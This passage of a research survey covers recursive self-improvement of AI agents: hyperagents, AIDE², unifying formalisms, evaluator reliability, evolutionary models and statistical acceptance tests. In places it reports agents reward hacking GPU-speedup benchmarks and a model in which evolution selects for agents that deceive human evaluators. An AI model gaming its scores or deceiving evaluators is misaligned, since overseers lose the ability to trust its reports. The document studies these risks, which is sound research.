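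A hyperagent avoids this regress by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one Python program. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including itself. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent has little more than a command line, a file editor, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

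Each round works as in the Darwin machine, except that the parent's meta agent decides what to change. It writes a modified copy of the whole program, and if the system later chooses that copy as a parent, the copy's own meta agent does the editing. The system chooses parents in almost the same way, but it compares each agent's score with the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed 0.5.

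The hyperagent does not control the language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* sets a different limit, using three levels. The first plays the games, the second rewrites the scaffold for playing, and the third rewrites the second's strategy for making those changes but can never edit itself. The paper measures gains by comparing the final scaffold with the original one, so its results do not show how much the third level contributed.

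A fixed evaluator can also limit progress. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything its test can distinguish, and describes a new method meant to overcome this limit.

#### Results and comparisons

On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin machine's published scores were four points higher on both sets of tasks, but people had designed its instructions for coding.

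Another experiment optimised hyperagents for two different domains at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, which a simulator uses to train a four-legged robot. During the search, the agent had to write reward functions that made the robot walk forward, but in the final test it had to write a new one that got the robot's body as high as possible.

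| Method, after 100 rounds | Paper review, median (95% interval) | Robotics, median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original meta agent does all the editing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

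The full system beat the version with a fixed meta agent, the version without an archive and the original Darwin machine by statistically significant margins. These margins were tested with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five runs per method, it can give a p-value below 0.05 only if it is one-sided and all five pairs of runs favour the same method. The direction of the effect was therefore very consistent, despite the few runs. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin machine was not significant. In the robotics test, however, the full system nearly always found that the robot should jump, while the adapted machine often only made it stand tall.

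The zeros in paper review make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't answer in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from fixing the format, and a score of 0.0 for another method mostly means that it didn't fix it. Comparison with an existing AI reviewer is a better measure of skill at the task. That reviewer scored 0.63, or eight fewer correct predictions than the improved agent on the 100 test papers.

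#### Moving a learned improver to a new domain

As with the Darwin machine, success with an editable meta agent does not by itself show that the later meta agents were better editors. *Hyperagents* tests this directly in a domain that the search had not used, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The measure is called improvement@k:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M,A)=S(A_k^*)-S(A)$$

A fixed meta agent $M$ makes up to $k$ new task agents, starting from $A$, and $A_k^*$ is the one that does best on a separate validation set. Both scores in the formula come from test problems. If $M$ weren't fixed, it could improve during the test, and the result would no longer measure its initial skill.

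With $k=50$, the median gain was zero for both the original meta agent and the meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin machine. Hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics gained 0.630, although their task agents also scored zero on maths grading at first. To find out whether the task agent or the meta agent was responsible, the experimenters transferred each separately.

| Part taken from the earlier run | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% interval |
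|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Comparing "neither" with "meta agent only" is a proper swap test because only the improver differs. Fixing the output format can't account for the whole gain, because guessing among the four possible grades would be right only about a quarter of the time.

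The learned meta agents had acquired tools that are useful in any domain. One tool recorded every agent's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes for later rounds. In one note, the hyperagent wrote that its 55th version was 63% accurate at paper review but accepted too few papers, while its 64th was 61% accurate and better balanced. It planned to combine their strengths.

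### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, built a nested system called AIDE² to improve a research agent. The Innermost Loop (2026), a newsletter, in *Welcome to July 15, 2026*, reported that Weco had found the first experimental evidence of "consistent recursive self-improvement". The company's full account followed in September, from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They write the two levels in the same form:

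$$x_i=a\big(x_{<i},\ r^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\big),\qquad a_k=a^{\text{out}}\big(a_{<k},\ g(a_{<k})\big)$$

On the left, the inner agent $a$ writes its next solution $x_i$ after seeing its earlier solutions and their public scores $r^{\text{pub}}$. On the right, the outer agent $a^{\text{out}}$ writes the next inner agent $a_k$ after seeing the earlier agents and their grades $g$. An agent's grade is the average score of its chosen solutions on private data, which the inner agent never sees. Grading on private data affected which agents were rejected, since about a quarter of the rejected agents that received a grade had beaten the current best on public scores but not on private ones.

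The inner agent began as a simplified version of AIDE and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing, and it ran on the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Every inner agent had the same spending limit per task, so none could raise its grade just by using more computation.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the production agent's 0.749. In two other runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

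The final agent divides its effort among five general approaches, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and no longer always develops the best solution. Every five steps, it tries a different approach on the best solution so far. It gives the model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. Some other ideas from program search did not help. An agent with islands and migration scored 0.021 below the best agent at the time. One that passed descendants' scores back to their ancestors, as UCT does, scored 0.004 below it, a difference that could be noise.

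One accepted change fixed a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed if any one failed. The fix was sensible, but it could raise an agent's grade without making the agent better at research. Results on tasks not used in the search are therefore more informative.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
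| MLE-bench, Kaggle competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly outperformed the starting agent. Its lead over the production agent is convincing on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-bench and FML-Bench it is about the size of the statistical uncertainty or smaller. Its lead in weather forecasting is large, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent, and the production agent's results varied widely.

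The new scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with it, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold. Part of the new scaffold's advantage probably came from its shorter prompts, since 48 of the starting agent's runs at this budget ended early when their prompts grew too long for the model.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked the agents to speed up pieces of GPU code, then checked whether the gains remained when the code ran in a real training program. An apparent speed-up counted as reward hacking if more than half of it disappeared or the code crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. The difference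 between the final and production agents is only about three of the 38 cases.

#### What was recursive about it

Srikanth and colleagues claim recursive self-improvement "at the harness layer", meaning in the scaffold rather than the model. They call the process recursive because each step edits the most recently accepted agent. But the production agent made every edit. By the stricter definition, which requires the improver to change too, the eight-day run was self-evolution but not recursive self-improvement.

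They tested the stricter claim separately, in what they call the ignition test. The agent from step 47 was the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent was the outer agent in three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the new outer agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the new outer agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to establish that it was faster. They say a conclusive test would cost too much. They did not try the original inner agent as the outer agent, so the test doesn't show whether the search had made the inner agent a better improver than it was at the start.

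### How good was the old improver?

These swap tests may have had different outcomes because one baseline was much easier to beat. The learned hyperagents were compared with an improver that could barely improve anything, while Weco's new agent was compared with a product that people had refined for two years.

Another experiment in *Hyperagents* fits this explanation. Transferred and original hyperagents both had 200 rounds on maths grading and could edit their own meta agents during the run. The transferred ones reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The learned improver's large advantage after 50 rounds seems to have been mainly a head start, since the original hyperagents could develop similar abilities when they had enough time and could edit themselves.

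Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, stresses that letting an improver change does not guarantee a better one, and tests this in a small artificial setting. A learner has to identify a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher about inputs that a separate program chooses. Each program could ask 12 questions per rule. Lu measured the average share of typical inputs that the learner could answer with certainty before it had fully identified the rule.

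Halfway through the experiment, Lu changed which inputs were common. After that, a fixed program averaged 9%, while one that kept revising itself averaged 50%. A program that restarted its revisions for each rule averaged 45%, so keeping earlier revisions gave a small benefit. But a simple greedy method, which chose questions using a current sample of inputs, did better than the self-revising program and needed less computation.

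## Can all these methods be written as one procedure?

All these methods can be written as one procedure if the goal is only to describe them. Every method so far makes a change, gets feedback on it and keeps something for the next round, and several groups of researchers have written this loop as a single equation. To predict how well a method will work, we would also need a consistent relationship between some measurable feature of the method and its gains.

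### One equation for models and scaffolds

Ren and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, describe an agent at step $t$ as a model plus a scaffold:

$$A_t=(\theta_t,\Sigma_t),\qquad \Sigma_t=(p_t,m_t,\mathcal T_t,g_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal T$ and control logic $g$. Self-improvement is an operator $\mathcal U$ that produces the next agent:

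$$A_{t+1}=\mathcal U\big(A_{1:t},\ \mathcal E(\pi_t;\,\Sigma_t,\mathcal C_t)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_t$ gives the probability of each action the agent might take, and $\mathcal C_t$ is the set of tasks or the environment. $\mathcal E$ runs the agent there to obtain a learning signal, such as test results, a critique or a proposed edit. $\Sigma_t$ appears inside $\mathcal E$ because the agent may inspect its own scaffold. $\mathcal U$ then turns the signal into a lasting change. It can use all the versions so far, $A_{1:t}$, so it can also undo a change. $A_t$ excludes temporary notes such as half-finished plans.

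Self-play changes $\theta$ but not $\Sigma$, while agent-code evolution does the opposite. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs at least two steps in this notation, because $\mathcal U$ must restore an agent from the archive before that agent can edit itself.

Program search fits less well because AlphaEvolve improves programs rather than the agent that writes them. Ren and colleagues list it under changes to the whole scaffold, which makes sense if we count its database as memory that later prompts draw on. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) avoids this problem by letting any artifact evolve. Its mechanism $\Pi$ uses a growing record of candidates, results, failures and costs to continue the search. $\Pi$ can be a fixed procedure or a general-purpose agent that chooses what to try.

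Nested agents raise a different problem, because $\mathcal U$ has no subscript and so appears never to change. Ren and colleagues get around this by letting an agent store an update procedure as a reusable skill, which other skills can then edit. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) instead makes the improver part of the system:

$$x_t=(M_t,H_t,D_t,T_t,\mathrm{Imp}_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Imp}_t(x_t)$$

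$M$ is the model, $H$ the scaffold, $D$ the system that produces and manages data, and $T$ the trainer. The improver $\mathrm{Imp}$ diagnoses a weakness, proposes changes, evaluates them and integrates the ones it accepts. Since $\mathrm{Imp}_t$ is part of $x_t$, it can also change itself.

With these parts, one example from each family fits into a single table.

| Family and example | What changes | Who proposes | What evaluates | What the system keeps | What the next round starts with |
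|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code: Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | An archived agent, after a separate model diagnoses a failure | Coding tests | Every child that can still edit code | An agent from the archive |
| Program search: AlphaEvolve | A program outside the agent | A language model | The user's scoring function | A varied set of good programs | A parent program and a few others as inspiration |
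| Self-play: Absolute Zero | The model's parameters | The model itself, as proposer and solver | Python | Valid puzzles and the updated parameters | The updated model |
| Nested agents: Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The parent's meta agent | Tests of the task agent | Working versions of the whole program | A program from the archive, with its own meta agent |

A table like this can suggest experiments. The Darwin machine lost nearly all its gains without an archive, whereas R-Zero and Absolute Zero continue from the latest model. With an archive, R-Zero could have returned to its third-round model when the fourth turned out worse. But it would have needed a way to detect the drop, and agreement among the Solver's answers is a poor measure of performance. Within program search, Gupta and colleagues went further and rebuilt two systems by adding parts to one greedy rule.

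### Why almost anything fits

The equation from Ren and colleagues rules out almost nothing. It can describe any sequence of agents, even one in which each is worse than the last, because $\mathcal U$ can be any function of the history, and we can define it as the function that turns each history into the next agent. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* explicitly includes a system that never changes, as the special case $x_{t+1}=x_t$.

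Ordinary optimisation also fits. Ren and colleagues require the learning signal to come from the agent's own activity. This excludes training on a fixed set of human examples but not reinforcement learning, which they say matches their equation for changes to the model. They consider changes to the scaffold different, because a new tool gives the agent new actions, while classical reinforcement learning assumes a fixed set of actions. This is a real difference in what a method may change, but it can't be used to predict how much the change will help.

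### Rival ways of sorting the methods

Chen, Wang and Qu sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. A system may improve its behaviour during use, its parameters through training, its evaluator, or the research process. People may review every change, audit the results of automatic scoring, or play no part. Nearly all the papers involve automatic scoring with human audits. Very few describe a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, the case Chen, Wang and Qu consider most consequential.

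They acknowledge two limitations. The scheme puts a system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods in three separate places, so it can't show that these are stages in one system's development. It also takes the objective as given, so it doesn't account for a system that has a reliable evaluator and makes steady progress towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

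*Agentic Evolution* (Microsoft's Sico Team, 2026) sorts roughly 300 papers by what evolves, how changes become lasting (the "consolidation pathway"), and whether selection is automatic or involves people. The team found that how consolidation fails depends on the pathway rather than on what evolves. New systems could contradict this finding, so it is more informative than the categories alone. The team also treats human judgement as something the process can change. It reviewed nearly 100 studies from psychology, education and economics and found that using AI without special safeguards can weaken people's ability to evaluate work independently. If so, a human evaluator may also become less reliable over a long run.

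*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) bases a third scheme on which parts evolve together. Agents may adapt to one another or to an environment that changes with them, or the mechanism of evolution may itself evolve.

Other authors number the levels of self-improvement, but their numbers don't match. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) puts recursive self-improvement at level 3. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, with a scale inspired by the one for self-driving cars, has a fixed improver at level 3 and starts recursion at level 4. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) has levels 0 to 5, and a preprint described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) has levels 1 to 5.

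Even on one scale, a system may be hard to place. The Darwin machine can rewrite only part of its improver, so whether it reaches level 4 on the self-driving-style scale depends on how much of the improver must be editable. *Who Improves the Robot?* offers a useful test for borderline components: whether the robot uses them while doing its task. A skill library that the robot uses during a task belongs to the task system, while reward code that runs only during training belongs to the improver.

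A system at a higher level controls more of the process, but that doesn't guarantee larger gains. Hyperagents can edit more of their own improvement procedure than the Darwin machine can, yet they scored slightly lower on the coding tasks the Darwin machine was designed for.

Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge this weakness. Two new kinds of method fit their scheme without any changes to it, which they take as some evidence that it will last. But they add that "a structure that accommodates every new result predicts nothing". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, similarly argues that we still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

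### Do better evaluators bring larger gains?

The best candidate for a common regularity concerns the evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by reliability and find that stronger self-improvement tends to go with a higher place in the ranking:

1. Formal checkers, such as proof checkers, accept only results that follow from the rules.
2. Execution tests run the code. They catch many errors, but a faulty program can still pass.
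3. Learned judges, such as a language model that grades essays, can only be as good as their own understanding, and a system can learn to exploit their mistakes.
4. Self-assessment uses the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. It is the cheapest kind of evaluation and the easiest to game.

The Sico Team similarly reports that automatic evolution produced its strongest results with deterministic checkers independent of the system, while other signals brought diminishing returns and sometimes made the system worse. The two surveys probably cover many of the same papers, so they should not count as two independent confirmations.

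Chen, Wang and Qu also cite some experimental support from the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round made the answers change more again. The study measured how much the answers changed, not how much they improved.

Chen, Wang and Qu call the ranking "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". One problem is that the evaluator varies with the task. Formal checkers are available mainly for mathematics and code, where models may improve faster for other reasons, such as plentiful training material. Chen, Wang and Qu also suspect that researchers prefer subjects where checking takes little effort, because experiments there are quick and easy to publish. That preference would produce more reported successes in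 those subjects even if the evaluator made no difference.

There are also exceptions. Chen, Wang and Qu describe work by Lin in which a model was trained on code with a reliable pass-or-fail reward, yet its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. In Pu and colleagues' self-play experiments, replacing Python verification with self-agreement did little harm once a check had removed faulty tasks.

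The four categories also overlap, so a language-model judge can be a better evaluator than a thin test suite even though it ranks lower. Suppose 30% of the answers are right. If the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, 79% of the answers it accepts are right. If the test suite accepts all the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, 63% of the answers it accepts are right.

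*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows how much can change even when the evaluator stays the same. In its experiment, a search repaired small logic programs by choosing AND, OR or XOR at each of seven points. An exact checker rejected each wrong program and returned an input on which it failed. One version of the search ignored these inputs and tried candidates in a fixed order. A second version used the same order but skipped any candidate that would fail on an input the checker had already returned. Both could solve all 2,187 tasks, but the first needed 1,094 checks on average and the second needed about 10. The saving in computation is smaller, because skipping candidates also takes computation. When Lu allowed changes at only four of the seven points, the search could solve only 81 tasks, and no evaluator could have raised that number.

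To establish the ranking as a law, researchers would therefore have to vary only the evaluator's reliability. They could choose tasks with an exact checker, such as proofs in the language Lean, and use the same model, search procedure and number of proposals in every run. Different runs would use different evaluators: the exact checker, a copy that gives wrong verdicts at a known rate, a language-model judge, and the model's own confidence. The exact checker would score every run's final results, but the system would not have access to those scores.

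The researchers would also need to replace the four categories with numbers, including the shares of right and wrong answers an evaluator accepts and how often it repeats the same mistake. If a curve fitted to these numbers correctly predicted the gains for new tasks and models, the pattern would deserve to be called a law. The curve may also drop sharply, as in the late collapse Pu and colleagues saw as they loosened their filter.

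### From a noisy evaluator to an expected gain

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) comes closest to stating such a law mathematically. Chojecki divides self-improvement into a generator that produces outputs, a verifier that weights them, and an updater that changes the system. A theorem in the paper states that any update that takes small steps based on samples can be written this way. This is again a description, but Chojecki also derives the Variance Inequality, a condition under which the expected gain is positive.

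A standard calculation from optimisation theory uses the same ingredients. Let $F$ be the ability we want to raise, and let $g$ be its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. An update changes the parameters by $\eta(\rho g+\text{noise})$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho$ measures how well the evaluator's preferences match the true goal. The noise averages zero, with variance $\sigma_G^2$ from generation and $\sigma_V^2$ from verification. If $L$ limits how sharply $F$ can curve, the expected gain is positive whenever

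$$\rho\lVert g\rVert^2>\frac{L\eta}{2}\left(\rho^2\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma_G^2+\sigma_V^2\right)$$

If $\lVert g\rVert^2=L=1$, $\rho=\eta=0.5$, and both variances are 1, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.56, so the condition fails. An exact checker with $\sigma_V^2=0$ lowers the right side to 0.31, which guarantees an expected gain. Halving the step size instead lowers it to 0.28, which also works. But if $\rho$ is zero or negative, no step size satisfies the condition. Random evaluator mistakes therefore slow progress, while a consistent preference for wrong answers can reverse it. A law based only on an evaluator's error rate would not distinguish these cases.

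Chojecki advises strengthening the verifier rather than the generator. But the condition is hard to use for forecasting. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still improve. Estimating $\rho$ requires knowing which changes would truly help, and Chojecki expects $\rho$ to fall as a system gets better at scoring well with an imperfect evaluator. The calculation also assumes small steps, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that replaces its file tool in one edit. Chojecki proposes measuring the rate of self-improvement by testing a system before and after it uses a fixed amount of compute, but this gives the gain only after the run.

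### Sixty papers out of 1,250

Only 60 of the 1,250 papers in Chen, Wang and Qu's collection, or about 5%, are about theory, limits or safety. Of the rest, 393 are about improvement during use, 340 about training, 318 about evaluators and 139 about automated research.

Chen, Wang and Qu warn that these proportions partly reflect how they searched. They found 871 papers with general queries, then added 379 from searches aimed at evaluators, training during use, and self-play without data. The additions lowered theory's share, but even if all 60 theory papers came from the original 871, they would make up only 7% of that set. One person classified the papers with the help of keyword rules, and about 54 of the added papers were off topic but stayed in the counts. The counts also exclude unpublished work inside AI companies.

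They suggest several reasons for the uneven numbers, all untested. One is that some kinds of research need expensive computing, but this can hardly explain the shortage of theory, which is cheap. More plausibly, they suggest that neither benchmarks nor companies' product plans reward work on theory and governance.

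## What has been proved about long runs of self-modification?

Few papers on self-improvement are theoretical, but some of those contain theorems about systems that change themselves many times. The theorems come from evolutionary biology, statistics, the theory of computation and the theory of search. Methods used in practice meet some of the theorems' assumptions much better than others.

### Evolution when agents design their successors

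Harris models self-designing AI systems as a population in which some types leave more descendants than others. The model builds on the Price equation, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let $x_n$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $n$, let $f_n$ be that type's fitness, and let $z_n$ be its value for some trait. Fitter types have more offspring, so a share $x_nf_n/\bar f$ of the next generation has parents of type $n$. If those offspring have an average trait of $z'_n$, the population average changes by

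$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_n \frac{x_nf_n}{\bar f}\,z'_n-\sum_n x_nz_n$$

We can split this into a comparison of the parents with the whole population and a comparison of the offspring with their own parents:

$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_n x_n\left(\frac{f_n}{\bar f}-1\right)z_n+\sum_n\frac{x_nf_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n-z_n)$$

The first sum is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait, which is the selection term. The second is the mutation term.

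In the earlier example, half the population has fitness 1, half has fitness 3, and the trait is fitness itself. A quarter of the next generation therefore has parents with fitness 1, and three quarters has parents with fitness 3. The table shows what happens if some offspring of fitness-3 parents have fitness 1, while all offspring of fitness-1 parents match their parents.

| Share of the fitter type's offspring with fitness 1 | Selection term | Mutation term | New average |
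|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| One third | +0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| One half | +0.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 |

Selection is equally strong in all three cases, but Fisher's theorem covers only the first.

In biology, a balance between selection and mutation does not have to favour the fittest type. Harris models fitness as a smooth peak, with offspring landing at random distances from their parents. If the peak is narrow, many offspring land outside it. With two dimensions of variation, a peak of height 1 that is about as wide as a typical mutation has a long-run growth factor of 0.38 per generation. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has a factor of 0.45, so its population outgrows the other. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

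When AI systems design their successors, the changes are neither small nor random, so the mutation term can outweigh the selection term and the population need not settle into a balance. Harris therefore uses an infinite tree of possible programs. Each branch leads from a program to one that it might design, with a probability determined by the parent program. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Evolution never returns to an earlier program.

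Long-run success in the tree depends on a program's lineage exponent:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the size of the lineage of program $n$ after $s$ generations, starting from one unit. Each generation multiplies that size by the lineage's average fitness, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those averages. Suppose one lineage has a fitness of 1.2 in every generation and another alternates between 2 and 0.5. The alternating lineage has the higher ordinary average, 1.25, but its exponent is 1 because each halving cancels a doubling. After 20 generations, the steady lineage is 38 times as large. The Huxley machine's clade metaproductivity is also based on an agent's descendants, but it concerns the best agent found within a finite budget.

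None of this guarantees that fitness will rise. Harris's counterexample is a tree with a single line, in which each program designs exactly one successor:

$$o\to n_1\to n_2\to n_3\to\cdots$$

The fitnesses along the line can be any numbers, for instance 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each generation contains only one program, so there is nothing to select between, and in this example fitness keeps falling towards zero. The model allows this, although it seems odd that a capable system would keep designing worse successors.

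#### What makes fitness rise

Harris proves that if fitness is bounded and a condition called $\eta$-locking holds, the population's average fitness converges to $f^*$, the highest value that descendants of the original program can reach or approach. Under $\eta$-locking, every program has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces more copies.

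To see why, suppose that $f^*=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, and consider the locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. The rest of the population can grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less cannot grow faster than that. Fitter unlocked programs turn at least a tenth of their offspring into locked copies, so the unlocked ones grow by a factor of at most $0.9\times 2=1.8$. The locked copies grow faster than either group and eventually take over the population. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

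The theorem does not guarantee quick progress. If the best locked copies have a fitness of 1.95, the proof shows only that they will grow about 13-fold relative to the rest in 100 generations. Locking is also essential, because average fitness may oscillate forever if programs have only a chance $\eta$ of producing offspring as fit as themselves and those offspring can produce worse ones.

The Darwin machine's archive works much like locked copies, because a series of bad edits can't destroy its best agent. But it protects only the best agent, since the archive also keeps weak ones and its average need not rise. The theorem also gives no value for $f^*$, which may be low if the first agent can design only a narrow range of successors.

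Harris notes that the AI systems in the model do not communicate, form coalitions, respond to human behaviour or adapt their designs to the rest of the population. They also cannot merge code from two lineages, so the model does not cover methods that draw on several lineages at once, such as AlphaEvolve and the Mendel machine.

Fitness may also differ from usefulness, because people may give computing resources to an agent that only seems useful. Harris considers a case in which deceiving human evaluators adds to an agent's fitness, and agents inherit the tendency to deceive independently of their capability. With $\eta$-locking and bounded fitness, evolution then drives both capability and deception to their highest reachable values.

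### Accepting a change only with enough evidence

In Harris's model, each program has an exact fitness, but a real evaluator measures an agent on a limited number of tasks. A useless change can therefore pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does grows over a long run. If a system tests 50 useless changes and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, that chance is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

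Reusing one test set adds to the problem because the system designs later changes after seeing what scored well on the same tasks. The Darwin machine's smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark suggests this effect.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, also points out that an ordinary significance test assumes the number of tasks was fixed in advance. A system that checks the result after every task and stops when it looks good is therefore more likely to mistake luck for improvement.

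Tests based on betting avoid this. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, run the current agent and the changed one on the same tasks. Let $X_i$ be the changed agent's score on task $i$ minus the current agent's. In its simplest form, the test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every task:

$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the change brings no improvement, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The system can therefore check the stake any number of times and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches $1/\alpha$.

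To limit the risk over the whole run, the system divides one error budget $\delta_0$ among all the changes it tests. In Sengupta's schedule, change number $k$ gets

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}$$

and its stake has to reach $1/\delta_k$. The shares add up to $\delta_0$ over an unlimited number of changes. With a budget of 5%, the chance of ever accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, however long the run. The constant matters: with 2 in place of 3.39, the shares would add up to 1.69 times the budget.

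However, later changes need stronger evidence. With $\lambda=0.5$ and tasks that an agent either solves or fails, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The threshold for the first change is about 33, which takes nine wins without a loss to reach, while the threshold for the tenth is about 3,900, which takes 21.

Wu and colleagues prove that such a budget works even if the system designs each change in response to earlier results. The proof depends on fresh evidence for each change, so the system must finalize the change before drawing the tasks that test it. The system must also be unable to alter the evaluator. It may redraw tasks at random from the same pool, but the guarantee then covers only that pool.

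#### What the stricter tests gain and cost

Wu and colleagues tested several rules for accepting changes on the task of choosing settings for a numerical integration method, a problem with known answers. A lenient rule accepted any change that came out ahead in eight comparisons. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. The budgeted test never did so in 2,000 runs, and its final settings solved 77.7% of the problems on average, compared with 75.8% for the lenient rule. However, it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons.

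A plain 5% limit on each change, with no shared budget, also made no mistakes and cost slightly less. When the problems required more accurate answers, even the lenient rule made no mistakes. In separate simulations, the shared budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but lowered final scores because the test rejected more of the useful changes. *PACE* (2026) limits only the risk of each decision and has no budget for the whole run. One correction it tried across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

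A change can also help with failed tasks but do harm on others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that a net gain is guaranteed if the gain from fixing failures exceeds the largest possible loss on the other tasks. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an edit adds 5 points to its overall score by fixing some of them. On the other 80%, its success rates rise or fall by an average of 5 percentage points. If all those changes are losses, they lower the overall score by 4 points, so the edit still gains at least 1 point. The guaranteed gains add up over a run if the system has enough evidence at every step and collects new reference data after each accepted change.

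This rule can't approve further changes once an agent is good enough, because too few failures are left to fix. For example, if the rule allows an average change of 5 points on solved tasks and subtracts another 3 points for measurement error, it can't approve anything once the agent solves about 92% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues show that measuring the actual losses can raise this limit, so the limit applies to what the rule can confirm rather than to how good the agent can become.

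When a process reuses a single test set, proving that it will stop is easier than proving that it will help. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on the number of accepted changes. If an agent starts at 0.5 on a scale up to 1 and every accepted change must add at least 0.02, the system can accept at most 25 changes. But the gains may exist only on the tasks in the reused test set, so the paper also tests saved versions on a separate set.

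A family of models flexible enough to fit any pattern, including random labels, can do well on past examples without learning anything useful for new ones. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that the standard guarantees for learning from examples survive self-modification if and only if this flexibility has a fixed upper limit. They propose requiring each modification to improve the validation score and keep flexibility under a cap.

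#### When the score is not the goal

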